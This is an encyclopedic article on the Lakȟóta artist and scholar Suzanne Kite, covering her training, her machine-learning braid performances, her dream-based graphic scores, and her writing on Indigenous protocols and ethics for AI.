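# Suzanne Kite: Oglála Lakȟóta Artist, Composer and Scholar of Indigenous AI

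## Training in music and art, and the doctorate at Concordia

Suzanne Kite, who works under the name Kite, is an Oglála Lakȟóta artist, composer and scholar. The Oglála are a division of the Lakȟóta, a people of the northern Great Plains. Kite teaches at Bard College in New York State and, according to CCS Bard's *Suzanne Kite*, directs a center there for Indigenous AI, which means designing or judging artificial intelligence by the knowledge and protocols of particular Indigenous communities. Her first degree was in music composition. She came to AI as a performer, using wearable instruments that run on machine learning, in which software infers rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. She is now known as much for her writing on how people should treat such machines as for her music.

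Her writing uses a few words in particular senses. An ontology is an account of what exists and what counts as a being. In Lakȟóta ontologies, according to the Vera List Center's catalogue for a New York exhibition, *Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye (There lies the road)* (2021), rocks, metals and minerals can have a will of their own and can be kin to people. "Nonhuman" therefore covers far more than animals. A protocol is the agreed right way to begin, conduct and maintain a relationship, as in a ceremony, not a technical standard for exchanging data between computers. University of Oregon's *Indigenous Protocol and AI* extends the definition to relationships with things most people assume are inanimate.

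In *Postmodernism Is Not Permission*, Kite (2023) explains how ontology and protocol are connected. Borrowing the phrase "contextualist ethics" from the theorist Jim Cheney, she argues that a community's ethics arise from its land, history and cosmology, and that the community builds its protocols from those ethics. A protocol therefore belongs to a place, and nobody can apply a Lakȟóta one as a general rule. In English, she calls making something with the correct protocol, and with care for everyone and everything affected, the "Good Way".

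Canadian universities use the term "research-creation" for research in which making art is part of both the method and the result, which is why a doctoral thesis could include a braid of synthetic hair.

### Degrees and dates

Kite was born in 1990 in Sylmar, a neighborhood of Los Angeles, according to the MIT List Visual Arts Center's exhibition guide *List Projects 31* (2025). She took a BFA in music composition at the California Institute of the Arts (CalArts) and an MFA at Bard's Milton Avery Graduate School. Her published biographies give no year for either degree, but *Introducing Suzanne Kite, PhD Graduate Research Assistant!* (Kite, 2017), a blog post welcoming her to Montreal, listed both on September 21, 2017. She had therefore finished both degrees, or was close enough to finishing the MFA to list it, when she began her doctorate at Concordia University at about that time. The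 post calls her a "PhD candidate", a title that universities usually keep for students who have passed their examinations, but this is weak evidence that she had passed hers, since the Trudeau Foundation's *Suzanne Kite* calls her a "PhD student" two years later.

Kite seems to have finished her doctorate in 2023. Bard College's *Suzanne Kite*, a page announcing performances for May 4–7, 2023, describes the dissertation as forthcoming, and the MIT List Visual Arts Center cites the finished text as a 2023 Concordia thesis.

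It is much harder to establish what the two arts programs taught her, because the biographies name no teacher at CalArts or Bard and describe no course. They do show what she was making by the end of that training. The 2017 post lists one piece each from 2015, 2016 and 2017, and the title of the 2016 piece is made up entirely of the letter x, brackets and plus signs. The post also mentions a body interface for movement performances, carbon fiber sculptures, video and sound installations, and Unheard Records, a label for experimental electronic music that she had just launched. As a composer, Kite had already moved well beyond writing for instruments when she arrived in Montreal.

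She still describes her work as a composer's. Kite (2020), in *Kite Artist Statement*, called her discipline "rooted in sound, composition, and listening" and added that listening can happen through silent things, such as a text or a sculpture. This is the clearest account of what she kept from music, but she wrote it three years into the doctorate, and it doesn't establish whether the idea came from CalArts, Bard, Lakȟóta teachers or her own practice.

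The same caution applies to most of the short biographies. Tulsa Artist Fellowship's *Kite*, the Trudeau Foundation's page and her Concordia staff page (Initiative for Indigenous Futures' *Suzanne Kite*) share whole sentences, which suggests that Kite supplied the text. Such pages are good evidence for posts and dates but weak evidence for influence. They also show a change in how she described her subject. On the staff page she studies contemporary Lakȟóta "mythologies and epistemologies" (accounts of how people come to know things). The later Trudeau page mentions only epistemologies, and the Tulsa page, from 2020 or 2021, uses "ontologies". Her question seems to have shifted from the stories people tell to the beings in them, though she kept some of the older vocabulary.

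Two awards supported Kite during her doctorate. In 2019 the Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation, a Canadian charity that funds doctoral students, made her a scholar and listed her program as fine arts. The Tulsa Artist Fellowship in Oklahoma followed for 2020–2021. She also held a one-year research fellowship at the Vera List Center for Art and Politics, part of The New School in New York, which led directly to an exhibition with the same title as her thesis.

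### Teachers in the family

Kite has said more about her relatives' influence on her music than about her schools'. Near the start of her dissertation, in a passage quoted by the MIT List Visual Arts Center, she writes that she comes "from families of artists" and credits both of her grandfathers. Her mother's father, Maȟpíya Nážin (Standing Cloud, also known as Bill Stover), was a Lakȟóta elder, and her other grandfather, Edwin Svigals, drew. They encouraged her to sing in ceremony and play the violin, and she got from them the habit of questioning what is known and what is unknown. Her aunt Alicia Svigals, a violinist in klezmer, the instrumental tradition of eastern European Jews, has performed with Kite from one of her scores.

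Maȟpíya Nážin's influence is the easiest to trace in Kite's scholarship, because she interviewed him and published the conversation in 2019. "The ears are a mind thing," he told her. When a spirit talks, he said, a person hears it through the spirit instead. Kite cites the remark in her dissertation to explain what she calls "a specifically Lakȟóta form of listening". The remark fits closely with her 2020 artist's statement, in which listening no longer needs audio. In the same interview he spoke of stones as teachers, each of which had taught him something or was still teaching him. Kite returns to this passage when she discusses what people can and cannot know about nonhuman beings.

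Kite had other Lakȟóta teachers. She says her framework came down to her through the family, and names her great-aunt Mary, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and her cousin Corey Stover, whom she also calls her spiritual brother. Corey Stover and Janis later appear as her collaborators.

In January 2016, before she moved to Montreal, Kite heard the Tuscarora scholar and artist Jolene Rickard use the word "cosmologyscape" in a presentation at the Banff Centre in Canada. Kite found the term revolutionary because it joined the sky world and the earth world in a single field of perception. In her dissertation, she defines it as the web of relationships in a place, among humans, between humans and nonhumans, and among nonhumans alone. "Place" here includes the land, the cosmos and everything between them.

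### Jason Edward Lewis's network and the 2019 workshops

The 2017 blog post welcomed Kite to the city and to a research group. Jason Edward Lewis, a poet and software designer of Hawaiian and Samoan descent, holds a research chair at Concordia in the "future imaginary", his term for the ways Indigenous people picture their own future. He also runs a laboratory for what Shift Space's *Jason Edward Lewis* calls "research/creation projects", which use computation as their artistic material. He and the Kanien'kehá:ka (Mohawk) artist Skawennati direct Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace (AbTeC), a network of artists, academics and technologists who make and criticize Indigenous virtual environments. AbTeC launched the Initiative for Indigenous Futures in 2015, according to ACAD's *Premier Visiting Speaker Series Skawennati and Jason Edward Lewis*.

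The Initiative was a partnership funded by Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. At its first symposium, in Toronto in September 2015, Skawennati presented its plans for artists' residencies and for workshops in storytelling and digital media, as Darian (2016) reported in *IIF Symposium Toronto*. One residency, in May and June 2018, went to Achimostawinan Games, an Indigenous-led studio then building what it called an Indigenous cybernoir, according to the Initiative for Indigenous Futures' *Indigenous Futures Cluster Presents*. Kite, a composer working with sensors and software, joined as a research assistant in 2017 and still held the post in December 2021. Other Indigenous artists there had been doing serious work with computers for years. In *Working Title*, Kite put Skawennati first among the artists who had made it possible for others to be taken seriously in computational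 media.

This program first took up AI at two workshops in Honolulu in 2019. The key question in the invitation, Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops*, was "from an Indigenous perspective, what should our relationship with A.I. be?" The wording implies that people can have a relationship with AI, whereas most work on AI ethics at the time started from the rights and interests of human users. Lewis made that contrast when Davidson (2020) interviewed him for CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that supported the project. He said that most guidelines for AI center on the human, which does not match most Indigenous methodologies, and that the protocols many Indigenous cultures already have for dealing respectfully with nonhumans might offer a way to approach AI.

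Participants spent the first workshop, on March 1–2, on introductions and extended brainstorming at a Hawaiian cultural center and a University of Hawaiʻi visualization laboratory. The second, which began on May 26, was a residency of about a week in two private houses, where participants wrote responses to the concerns raised in March. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group reports that 35 people accepted the invitation, including members of Māori, Cree, Cherokee and Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian) communities and several non-Indigenous scholars. Arista, Davison and colleagues put attendance at 30 for the first workshop and 15 for the second. The writing became a position paper in 2020, to which Kite contributed.

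Sources differ on Kite's role in the working group. Its own pages list her as "Global Coordinator", separately from the organizers, who were Lewis, Angie Abdilla, ʻŌiwi Parker Jones and Noelani Arista. The University of Oregon counts her among the organizers, while CIFAR's list of the leadership team does not include her. She probably helped to run the workshops without leading them, which would be normal for a doctoral student. She also presented the results in public, with Lewis at a conference in Vancouver in May 2019, before the second workshop met, and on a panel in New Zealand that June.

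The Vera List Center describes Lewis as one of Kite's "artistic and research collaborators", and Kite thanks him in the catalogue, but the public record of their work together doesn't establish that he supervised her thesis.

### The dissertation

Kite called the thesis *Hél čhaŋkú kiŋ ȟpáye*, which she translates as "There Lies the Road", and subtitled it *How to Make Art in a Good Way*. While she was still working on it, Bard College described it as a dissertation with sound and video work and an interactive installation. The installation ran for ten days at PS122 Gallery in New York in December 2021. It included the sensor-fitted braid she performs with, an arrangement of stones titled *I composed this music*, and two videos made with people she had interviewed. The catalogue includes her notes on method, and at least one phrase from them, about stars and stones in an "ancient and future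 dance", reappears in the dissertation.

In her fieldwork, Kite turned the question in the thesis's subtitle into a composer's question, asking where new songs come from. She asked Santee Witt, a Lakȟóta musician who leads ceremonies in the Native American Church. Witt told her that when he sings a certain song, the birds in a tree outside his house join in, and that to him they sound like the whistles of the Sun Dance, a major Lakȟóta ceremony. Kite argues that Witt answers the question by what he does. In her analysis, he is "the channel, prayer is the protocol", and a song comes to him in return. On this account, a composer receives a song within a relationship, and the craft lies largely in conducting that relationship properly. Witt also told her that there was a lot he could not talk about. Her method respects this refusal, so the thesis leaves out some of what would explain the songs.

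In other conversations, John Duane Goes In Center told Kite about agates from the Black Hills, half a billion years old, and about Inyan, or Rock, who in the Lakȟóta story was lonely and bled dry to create the world. In his view, stones have healing power because they took part in creation. Scott Benesiinaabandan, an Anishinaabe artist, told her that dreaming is "the most important technology we have" because it connects one day to another and one idea to the next.

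Kite based a set of diagrams on these talks, each showing a different view of how someone makes an artwork or an AI. One is a dome that holds earth and stars, the knowable and the unknowable, with the act of creation floating in the middle. The dome's seven lines come from the sweat lodge, where people honor the four directions, the heavens, the earth and themselves. Another diagram is the *kapemni*, a twisting, hourglass-shaped vortex that stands for the moment when an idea arrives from the Other World. In return, the maker has to give thanks and "feast" the tools, as one would feed guests at a ceremony, and should try to give more than was received.

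Kite connects songs to computers through stones, which she writes are nonhuman beings that communicate with Lakȟóta people. In her account, songs come from listening to stones through ceremony, and art gives these relationships physical form. Computers are "melted stones mined from the earth", and the mines are in somebody's territory, which has its own human and nonhuman inhabitants. Anyone who forms a relationship with an AI therefore also forms one with the stones and the mines. To do that ethically, she argues, people must reconsider the ontological status of every part of the machine, including the ground its materials came from.

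The argument is weak where it moves from stones to processors. In the year of the dissertation, Kite writes of Lakȟóta relationships with "some stones", and says only that people "could theoretically" use the same protocols to develop relationships with entities they have not met before. A processor doesn't obviously inherit the standing of a stone that an elder has known for decades. Yet much of her conclusion doesn't depend on that step. A reader who doubts that silicon can listen may still accept that whoever builds a computer owes something to the land and the people at the mine. But without the ontology, this reader has no reason to accept the further duty to the machine itself, which includes thanks and feasting.

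Kite's fieldwork can't settle the point for an outsider, and she doesn't seem to have designed it to. She spoke with relatives, friends and fellow artists, people with whom she already had obligations. Their accounts are good evidence of how they understand their own making, but they are not a survey of Lakȟóta opinion. Since she holds that ethics grows out of a particular place and its relationships, she would probably have thought a survey was the wrong method.

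## Performances and scores made with machine learning

The braid that Kite exhibited alongside her doctoral research is also her main instrument. It is about four meters long, according to Ironcloud's 2025 MIT Technology Review article, *Indigenous knowledge meets artificial intelligence*. Kite has made electronic interfaces for the body since 2013 and has used machine learning since 2017, according to United States Artists' *Kite*. She calls the braid "something between instrument and sculpture". She built the first version with James Hurwitz and later expanded it with Devin Ronneberg, an artist of Native Hawaiian descent.

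### From movement to sound

Sensors and wires run through the artificial hair. The MIT List Visual Arts Center says they capture movement and touch but doesn't name the type of sensor. Ironcloud writes that the braid detects the force and rhythm of Kite's gestures, so the sensors could measure bend, acceleration, pressure or some mixture. The computer receives a stream of numbers, and somebody has to decide how those numbers change the sound.

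Physics determines the answer to that question on a violin, but the designer of an electronic instrument has to choose it by creating a mapping, the link between sensor readings and sound settings. Fiebrink explains in *Interactive Machine Learning for Music* that writing a mapping by hand is slow even for expert programmers. An instrument may have dozens of readings and settings, and many sensors give slightly different values each time a player repeats a gesture.

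As a doctoral student at Princeton University, Rebecca Fiebrink wrote a program called the Wekinator to spare musicians this work. The critic Rachel Tang (2025), in *Kite: When Dreams Become Datasets*, identifies it as the software used with the braid in a 2021 performance. To use the Wekinator, a performer holds the instrument in some position and chooses the sound she wants there. The program stores the sensor readings and the sound settings together as one example. When she has recorded enough examples, she starts the training, in which an algorithm fits a rule linking readings to settings. As she plays, the program applies the rule to new readings and sends the resulting settings to another program that makes the sound or controls lights or video.

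The arithmetic is easiest to see with one sensor. The numbers here are invented for illustration and don't come from Kite's system. Suppose the sensor reads 10 when the braid hangs straight and 60 when she folds it double. She wants a drone at 200 hertz (vibrations per second) in the first position and at 450 hertz in the second, and records those two pairs. A straight line fits both:

pitch = 150 + 5 × reading

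If she bends the braid to a reading of 30, a position she never recorded, the computer plays 300 hertz. At a reading of 80, well outside the range of her examples, it plays 550 hertz.

Now suppose she finds the middle of the range dull and records a third pair, a reading of 35 with 400 hertz, where the old rule gave 325. No straight line passes through all three points. The line with the smallest total squared error is:

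pitch = 175 + 5 × reading

Every position on the braid now sounds 25 hertz higher, including the two she was happy with. The Wekinator can also use neural networks to fit curves, and can run several rules at once, one for each sound setting. But changing an example can still have effects elsewhere, which is partly why Fiebrink argues that an instrument maker has to play a mapping to judge it, rather than rely on an accuracy score.

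### Whether the braid learns on stage

Tang writes that the braid is "actively listening and learning" as Kite performs. This is probably wrong if "learning" has its technical meaning. In the example above, bending the braid to 30 would produce the same pitch every time, because the rule changes only when somebody supplies new examples and runs the training again. *Real-time Human Interaction with Supervised Learning Algorithms for Music Composition and Performance* (Fiebrink, 2011) treats making the examples and applying the trained rule to live input as separate steps.

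The software lets a performer record examples and retrain it in front of an audience. *A Meta-Instrument for Interactive, On-the-Fly Machine Learning* (Fiebrink, Trueman and Cook, 2009) describes it as designed for quick alternation between the two. Training can take a few seconds or less, and another program can trigger it with a message. Yet neither Tang nor the MIT List Visual Arts Center describes Kite doing either on stage, and Kite speaks of the training in the past tense. Most likely the rule stays fixed during a show and the sound changes because she moves.

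Kite adapts to what she hears, and some of her pieces make that very hard. In *Listener*, which she performed in Linz, Austria, in 2018, she recites poetry while moving the braid. The system records her voice and shuffles the recording every ten seconds, and she can hear only the shuffled version, which disturbs her speech. In a conversation printed in *Practising the Unattainable* (Bellow and Kite, 2021), she told the poet Riel Bellow that trying to keep talking was overwhelming, and that the setup put her into a listening state she can't reach in normal life.

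Kite also uses the braid with other people's music. For her 2020 album *People You Must Look at Me*, she recorded skilled improvisers one at a time over a backing track, arranged the recordings into a form with a death at its center, and then performed over them with the braid. Tang describes a similar method in the 2021 performance, where a solo viola and shimmering strings changed in real time as Kite moved.

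### *Her hair was heavy* and *Telling Rock*

*Pȟehíŋ kiŋ líla akhíšoke. (Her hair was heavy.)* (2019) is one of the earliest performances with the braid. Kite first performed it at the Intertribal Noise Symposium, which the artist Nathan Young curated as a forum for Indigenous electronic music. She developed the movement with the Muscogee choreographer Olivia Camfield. The movement alternates between frantic and methodical, and at one point Kite pulls her mouth open in a silent scream.

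According to the MIT List Visual Arts Center, the piece uses machine learning in three ways. The braid's sensors control the playback of a spoken text, which growling synthesizers, a call to prayer and bursts of foreign radio sometimes drown out. Another algorithm alters the video behind Kite in response to the audio. The text came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that writes by predicting the next word. Its speaker keeps asking, "Am I real?" The piece ends with a version of the Lord's Prayer that is addressed to uranium and asks for daily isotopes and deliverance from radiation.

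At the time, Kite was researching American conspiracy culture and the effects of nuclear weapons development on Indigenous people. She has written that the performance "turns away from healthy relationships with stones". The uranium prayer therefore depicts a relationship contrary to her own ethics, in which people worship a material for its power.

Kite calls the work a "feeble human attempt" to listen with the body instead of the ears. She was tired, and she told Tang that the braid became "so heavy, and honestly kind of gross" as she swung it around and dragged it across the floor. People usually encounter AI as text or sound from a distant machine, and can easily forget that it is physical.

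*Ínyan Iyé (Telling Rock)*, which Kite and Ronneberg made in the same year, is an installation whose hardware includes several braids that hang together. Visitors can move the braids, and a voice and lights respond. The voice tells them, "The rock speaks beyond hearing". In a related installation, *Itówapi Čík'ala (Little Picture)*, Kite and Ronneberg invite listeners to answer the work by bending its braids, which changes the sound.

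The materials list for *Telling Rock* includes song, power, sound, "machine learning decisions", processors, handmade circuitry, fiberglass, gold, silver, copper, aluminum and silicon. Kite gives the same list for the computer system in *Her hair was heavy*. A museum label would normally say "electronics" or "mixed media". Kite names each element, which makes a visitor think about where it came from. She also lists decisions among the metals, treating the software's output as another thing that somebody had to make.

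Her question about what computers are made of seems to have grown out of working with hardware in this way. She had built her own computer, and in 2018 she and Young made *Something is Coming*, a performance that turned water into electronic noise. Talking about it with Bellow, she asked whether the source of power was the song or "the river that has been dammed to power the speakers". The same reasoning traces a circuit board back to a mine. She learned the Lakȟóta teaching about stones from relatives, and it is far older than the braid, so the idea can't have begun with the hardware. But the hardware gave her a reason to apply the teaching to processors, and she develops that argument in her writings.

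### Scores made from dreams

*Her hair was heavy* and *Take Care My Boy* (2021), a later noise piece with the braid, did not begin from scores and were transcribed only after they were performed. Over the same years, Kite was developing another way of composing, in which the score begins as a dream and comes before the performance.

The symbols come from the "shape kit" in the Lakȟóta graphic designer Sadie Red Wing's 2016 master's thesis at North Carolina State University. The kit contains geometric signs, such as feather, house, lightning and cloud, that Lakȟóta women used in quillwork, the decoration of hide with dyed porcupine quills. Its rules let a designer repeat a shape, reflect it or combine it with others. To make a graphic score, which gives musicians shapes instead of notes, Kite chooses signs for what happened in a dream and builds them into a pattern by these rules.

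Tang describes some of these patterns as "AI translations" of Kite's dreams. The MIT List Visual Arts Center and Hanss Lujan Torres (2024), in *Kite*, a portfolio for the magazine *Esse*, attribute the patterns to the shape kit. Their account is more convincing because the List Center names the people and tools at each step and includes no translating algorithm. The confusion may come from a project that Creative Capital's *Ohutkan / Wachacha Wiwihanble (Dreaming Roots / Blooms)* lists as still in progress. Kite plans to train a "simple computer system" for it to associate Lakȟóta-style designs with Lakȟóta words, and to generate new designs from recordings of her brain activity while she sleeps on a hill in South Dakota.

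Some of the first scores were embroideries. Kite made *Wichahpih'a* (2020) in silver thread on blue satin, using a machine that can sew with electrically conductive thread. She wanted a musician to read it with their fingers and then play it. She told Bellow that she didn't yet fully understand what the pattern meant to her. The design in *Iron Road* (2021) is an arrangement of stones that tells the story of how one of Kite's ancestors escaped the massacre at Wounded Knee, where the US Army killed hundreds of Lakȟóta in 1890. According to Tinworks Art's *Kite*, the people speaking in the accompanying video give visitors the vocabulary they need to read the stones.

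Third Coast Percussion, a Chicago quartet, commissioned *Wógligleya* (2021), and Kite taught the four players to use the shape kit. Each player drew one of their own dreams. The designer Unna Regino combined the four drawings into a single score, and Giorgi Janiashvili animated it for projection during the concert. The players begin with noise, then work through the symbols, playing a sound they agreed on beforehand for each one. At the center of the design, they hold a chord while Santee Witt, the ceremonial musician Kite interviewed for her dissertation, performs a piece of his own. Then they go back through the score and end in noise.

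A percussionist who decides what "lightning" will sound like is making a mapping, just as Kite does when she pairs a bend in the braid with a pitch. The Wekinator then uses a formula to fill the gaps between her examples, whereas the percussionists do this by listening to one another.

Kite's first score for full orchestra, *Wičhíŋčala Šakówiŋ* (Seven Little Girls), is named after the Lakȟóta constellation also known as the Pleiades, which corresponds to Black Elk Peak in South Dakota. The American Composers Orchestra commissioned it, and the Tucson Symphony Orchestra premiered it in September 2024. (Ironcloud uses the same title for a 2023 installation with the braid and stones.) The musicians get a graphic score and written instructions for what Kite calls a "mutual dream". They must repeat a passage until a "dreamlike state is achieved", and do this seven times, once for each star. The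 instruction gives no number of bars, so the players have to judge together when they have reached that state. Kite also tells them to make no sound "without a listening ear" to another being, another player or the stars.

*Wičháȟpi Wóihaŋbleya (Dreamlike Star)* (2024) combines the scores and the braid. It began with designs based on three months of Kite's dreams. In 2023 she sent them week by week to a New York gallery, where an embroidery machine stitched them onto a long roll of fabric and guest musicians played from the cloth. She then condensed the designs into one compact score, which appears in the installation as small stones on a mirrored floor, an animated projection and a print on the wall. The soundtrack layers an orchestral version of the score with a poem read forward and then backward.

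For the solo performance, Camfield gave each symbol in the shape kit a movement. Kite stands among the stones and moves through the score symbol by symbol until she reaches the center, then repeats the movements in reverse. Sensors on her body and in the braid send data to a program by Sean Hellfritsch, which shifts the pitch of the audio and distorts or delays it. People chose the rules for every step that turns a dream into a symbol, a gesture, sensor readings and finally sound.

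### Small models, critics and ethical claims

*Dreamlike Star* was the centerpiece of Kite's exhibition at the MIT List Visual Arts Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from January 30 to May 18, 2025. According to CCS Bard, she also took part in the 2024 Whitney Biennial in New York, a major survey of contemporary American art.

By then most people associated AI with very large models. When Ironcloud asked Kite about her own model, she called it "small and intimate." "It's my data," she said. "It's my training set. I know exactly what I did to train it." She said she was an artist who didn't make tech demos and had no particular interest in making the most advanced technology.

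The claim is plausible for the braid. According to Fiebrink, a simple mapping may need fewer than ten examples, and the obvious person to supply them is whoever is building the instrument. The claim is harder to extend to the texts. In a note to *Androids Made of Mourning Metals*, a 2022 text in which a machine demands an apology to its metals, Kite explains that most of the language came from GPT-2 trained on a "curated library". She would know what was in that library, but OpenAI had first trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages that she had no say in choosing.

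Fiebrink warns that a small model trained on one person's movements may fail unexpectedly for somebody else. That would matter a great deal in a medical device, but an unexpected sound may be welcome in an installation that strangers handle. Fiebrink counts such surprises among the benefits of the method.

Ironcloud interprets Kite's installations as working prototypes of "consent-based AI" because they require the viewer's physical presence and give something back. Presence is weak evidence of consent, since security cameras also depend on people being in front of them. Visitors' choice to take hold of a braid in *Telling Rock* is better evidence, as is the percussionists' choice of which dreams to draw in *Wógligleya*.

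Other critics have concentrated on who can understand the work. Tang and the List Center both cite Dylan Robinson, a Stó:lō scholar who uses the phrase "hungry listening" for a settler habit of treating Indigenous song as something to capture and consume. Tang argues that Kite's scores resist this because different communities can read different amounts of them. The List Center argues that *Her hair was heavy* and *Take Care My Boy* resist it because both evade conventional notation, and no performance, text or video of either one counts as the authoritative version. Bellow's essay for the Vera List Center goes further and calls the 2021 exhibition "an open ceremony". These readings are all sympathetic, and the institution presenting the show commissioned Bellow's. They explain Kite's intentions well but do little to test her claims.

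Her art does support some of those claims. It proves that a musician can make a serious body of work with a model trained on her own data, and that collaborators can contribute while keeping some of their knowledge private. When Kite's exhibition *Dreaming with AI* opened in Santa Fe, the Albuquerque Journal's *Suzanne Kite's 'Dreaming with AI' at MoCNA invites play and reflection* raised a question that her art can make hard to avoid, which is what AI means for cultures that see crystals and minerals as sentient, given that computers run on both. But no performance can establish that the minerals are sentient. A braid that responds to touch would behave the same way whether or not it was sentient, and visitors who feel a presence in the gallery have learned something about themselves.

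In her 2023 essay on postmodernism, Kite argues that artists perpetuate colonialism through their work when they disrespect nonhuman beings. By that standard, the materials list for *Telling Rock* is incomplete because it includes the gold, silver and copper but not the ground they came from.

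## Her writings on AI and ethics

In July 2018, Kite published *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista et al., 2018) with Jason Edward Lewis, the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista and the Plains Cree performance artist Archer Pechawis. They start from the belief, common to many Indigenous traditions, that human beings are not the center of creation, and ask how AI would fit into a family that already includes animals, rocks and wind. The paper was also Kite's first argument in print that the materials in computers come from mines, a year before she listed the metals in *Telling Rock*.

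### *Making Kin with the Machines*

Lewis and colleagues were answering "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto that Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had published in November 2017. Ito criticized "Singularitarians", who in his account believe that computers will eventually be able to simulate the whole messy world. Lewis and colleagues share his dislike of that view and agree that everything is interconnected, but they object that he still puts human flourishing first. They cite his praise for the IEEE, an engineers' association that was writing AI guidelines around "human well-being". In response to Ito's proposal of an "extended intelligence", they propose extending the "circle of relationships" to include robot dogs, today's software and any conscious machine that may follow.

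Lewis (2020) recounts in *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* that Arista saw a call for essays responding to the manifesto and sent it to him. Their entry was one of the competition's winners, according to Garcia in *There Is No "Artificial" Intelligence*, and MIT's *Journal of Design and Science* published it. MIT Press reprinted the essay, which argues against putting humans first, as the first chapter of *Against Reduction: Designing a Human Future with Machines* (Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2021). Rural Intelligence's March 2026 article *Lakota-Led AI Research Explores Ethics Through Indigenous Knowledge* calls it "widely considered the founding text" of Indigenous AI. In his introduction to the position paper, Lewis treats it as one starting point among several, alongside a 2017 paper by Angie Abdilla on Aboriginal knowledge and robotics.

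Arista, Pechawis and Kite each wrote a section from their own tradition. Arista suggests treating AI as Hawaiians treat the land that feeds them, and objects to the current view of AI as a tool or slave that adds to its developers' power. Pechawis explains that the Cree language sorts things into animate and inanimate, and that things can change category, as some toys do when they become animate while a child is playing with them. He asked Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, whether AIs could be kin. Goulet immediately turned to grammar and explained which word for "younger sibling" or "older sister" one would use.

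Kite's section comes last, under the label "Author 4". She begins by asking how people can have relations with AI if they have no ontology that defines who can be a relation. Until people accept that nonhumans are beings at all, she argues, they can't form a relationship with any of them, however clever it is. Her argument starts with how people regard nonhumans, whereas most debate about the moral standing of machines starts with whether a machine is conscious and then turns to what people owe it.

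In Lakȟóta ontology, nonhumans can have agency and relationships. Kite quotes the anthropologist David Posthumus, whose list of such entities includes rocks, trees, weather, medicine bundles and weapons. A machine would therefore be one more unfamiliar being among many. The Lakȟóta ceremony for making relatives, the *huŋká*, creates human relatives, but Kite takes from it the rule of reciprocity, which she thinks governs every relationship. A person who wants to become *huŋká* must be able to provide the feasts and should be ready to give away everything he owns.

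Her next premise is that spirits come from the stars. In the Lakȟóta account she gives, a powerful entity called Tákuškaŋškaŋ gives each being its breath and its spirit. Humans can see spirits, draw them out and even bribe them, but cannot create them. This rules out two familiar stories about AI, that a machine wakes up by itself and that its inventor gives it life. Kite also asks, but doesn't answer, whether machines already contain spirits that something else gave them.

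Her last premise is an early version of the argument about stones and mines in her dissertation. Kite cites her grandfather, who spoke of stones as ancestors that see, know and want to help, and concludes that "relations with AI are therefore relations with exploited resources".

Kite says she is not arguing about which entities qualify as relations or are intelligent enough to deserve them. In her view, Lakȟóta ontology makes those questions irrelevant. Her argument doesn't depend on what machines can do, so it needs no revision now that AI has become far more capable. This advantage was less obvious in 2018, when she and her three co-authors thought that AI with full human intelligence was a long way off.

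The boldest claim in her section is that nothing is safe from slavery while people hold an ontology that "can enslave even a single object". This is more persuasive as a warning about categories than as a literal claim, which is hard to believe because people use tools without enslaving anyone. Once a society has a class of things to which nobody owes anything, whoever holds power can move people into it. The four authors' joint conclusion gives the history behind this warning, in which scientists and preachers declared Indigenous people nonhuman.

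But if beings aren't sorted, and the miner, the river, the ore and the program all have standing, a person who builds a computer needs a way to choose between them when their interests conflict. Kite's 2018 section doesn't offer one, though she tried to write instructions two years later.

### The sweat lodge and the computer

"How to Build Anything Ethically" is Kite's chapter in the position paper that Lewis edited after the Honolulu workshops. She wrote it in discussion with her cousin Corey Stover, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan. The chapter centers on a stage-by-stage comparison between building a sweat lodge and building a computer to house an AI. The lodge suits her purpose because it is also a piece of equipment, which people build to learn about the world. They know they have built it in a Good Way when they have followed every step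 of the protocol.

| Stage | Sweat lodge | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The builder first tends the fire for someone else's lodge | The builder studies with people who know computing, ethics and mining |
| Need | A family or community needs purification, prayer or medicine | An AI program needs a physical home |
| Those affected | Stones, plants, animals, people and spirits | The raw materials, the communities near the mine, and the people who transport, build and use the device |
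| Materials | The builder offers tobacco for the willows, the water and everything else | The makers pay fair wages and restore the land |
| Assembly | The builder prays each time two poles cross | The designer gives the circuit layout a meaning as well as a function |
| Completion | The community holds a feast for the spirit | The makers name the computer and announce it to everyone it affects |
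| End | The stones crumble and the willow returns to the earth | The makers repair, reuse or recycle every part |

Some of these parallels are looser than others. Kite compares singers who wake the spirits of the stones to a programmer who starts a program, which gives an engineer nothing to do differently. The materials stage would change what an engineer does. Corey Stover says that people shouldn't take what "can't be replaced in a reasonable amount of time", and that it is sometimes better to look elsewhere than to destroy a whole family of willows. Willow grows back within a few years, but copper ore doesn't, so all mining fails his test. Kite accepts this and calls for research into computers that use no new material and, eventually, nothing that anyone has mined.

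No manufacturer can do this, and she admits that some of her proposals are not yet possible. She writes that others would require a radical change in how technology companies operate. Her more immediate demands are for regulation, fair wages, recyclable parts and a legal right to repair, which are ordinary policies that don't depend on a belief about stones. Kite writes that she is asking people only to consider at what point they begin to respect things outside themselves, not to think of the computer as sacred.

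The chapter is mostly about hardware, because Kite holds that AI cannot be ethical until its physical components are. Other contributors worried more about data. Caroline Running Wolf, a Crow researcher whom Davidson interviewed about the paper, said that for Indigenous communities data includes "the sacred stories and voices of our ancestors". Kite addresses this concern by dividing an AI into eight "protocol streams", including the data, the programming language, the software and its governance, each with its own protocol.

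For every stream she supplies the same eleven questions:

- Who are the elders and knowledge keepers for this protocol?
- Which people and nonhumans does it affect, past, present and future?
- What materials does it need?
- How do the makers compensate those affected or the materials' owners, and what does the compensation do to them?
- What methods of construction are ethical?
- How should the makers prepare the parts?
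- How can they run the result ethically?
- What does the process transform?
- How can they finish it openly, so that those affected know what it is?
- How will they look after it in use?
- How will they end it?

Kite was still teaching from a list of eleven questions in November 2023, when she lectured at the University of Waterloo in Canada. CUNY's *What's the Art in Artificial Intelligence?*, a teaching guide to the lecture, has students write down the questions and then imagine their own protocol stream.

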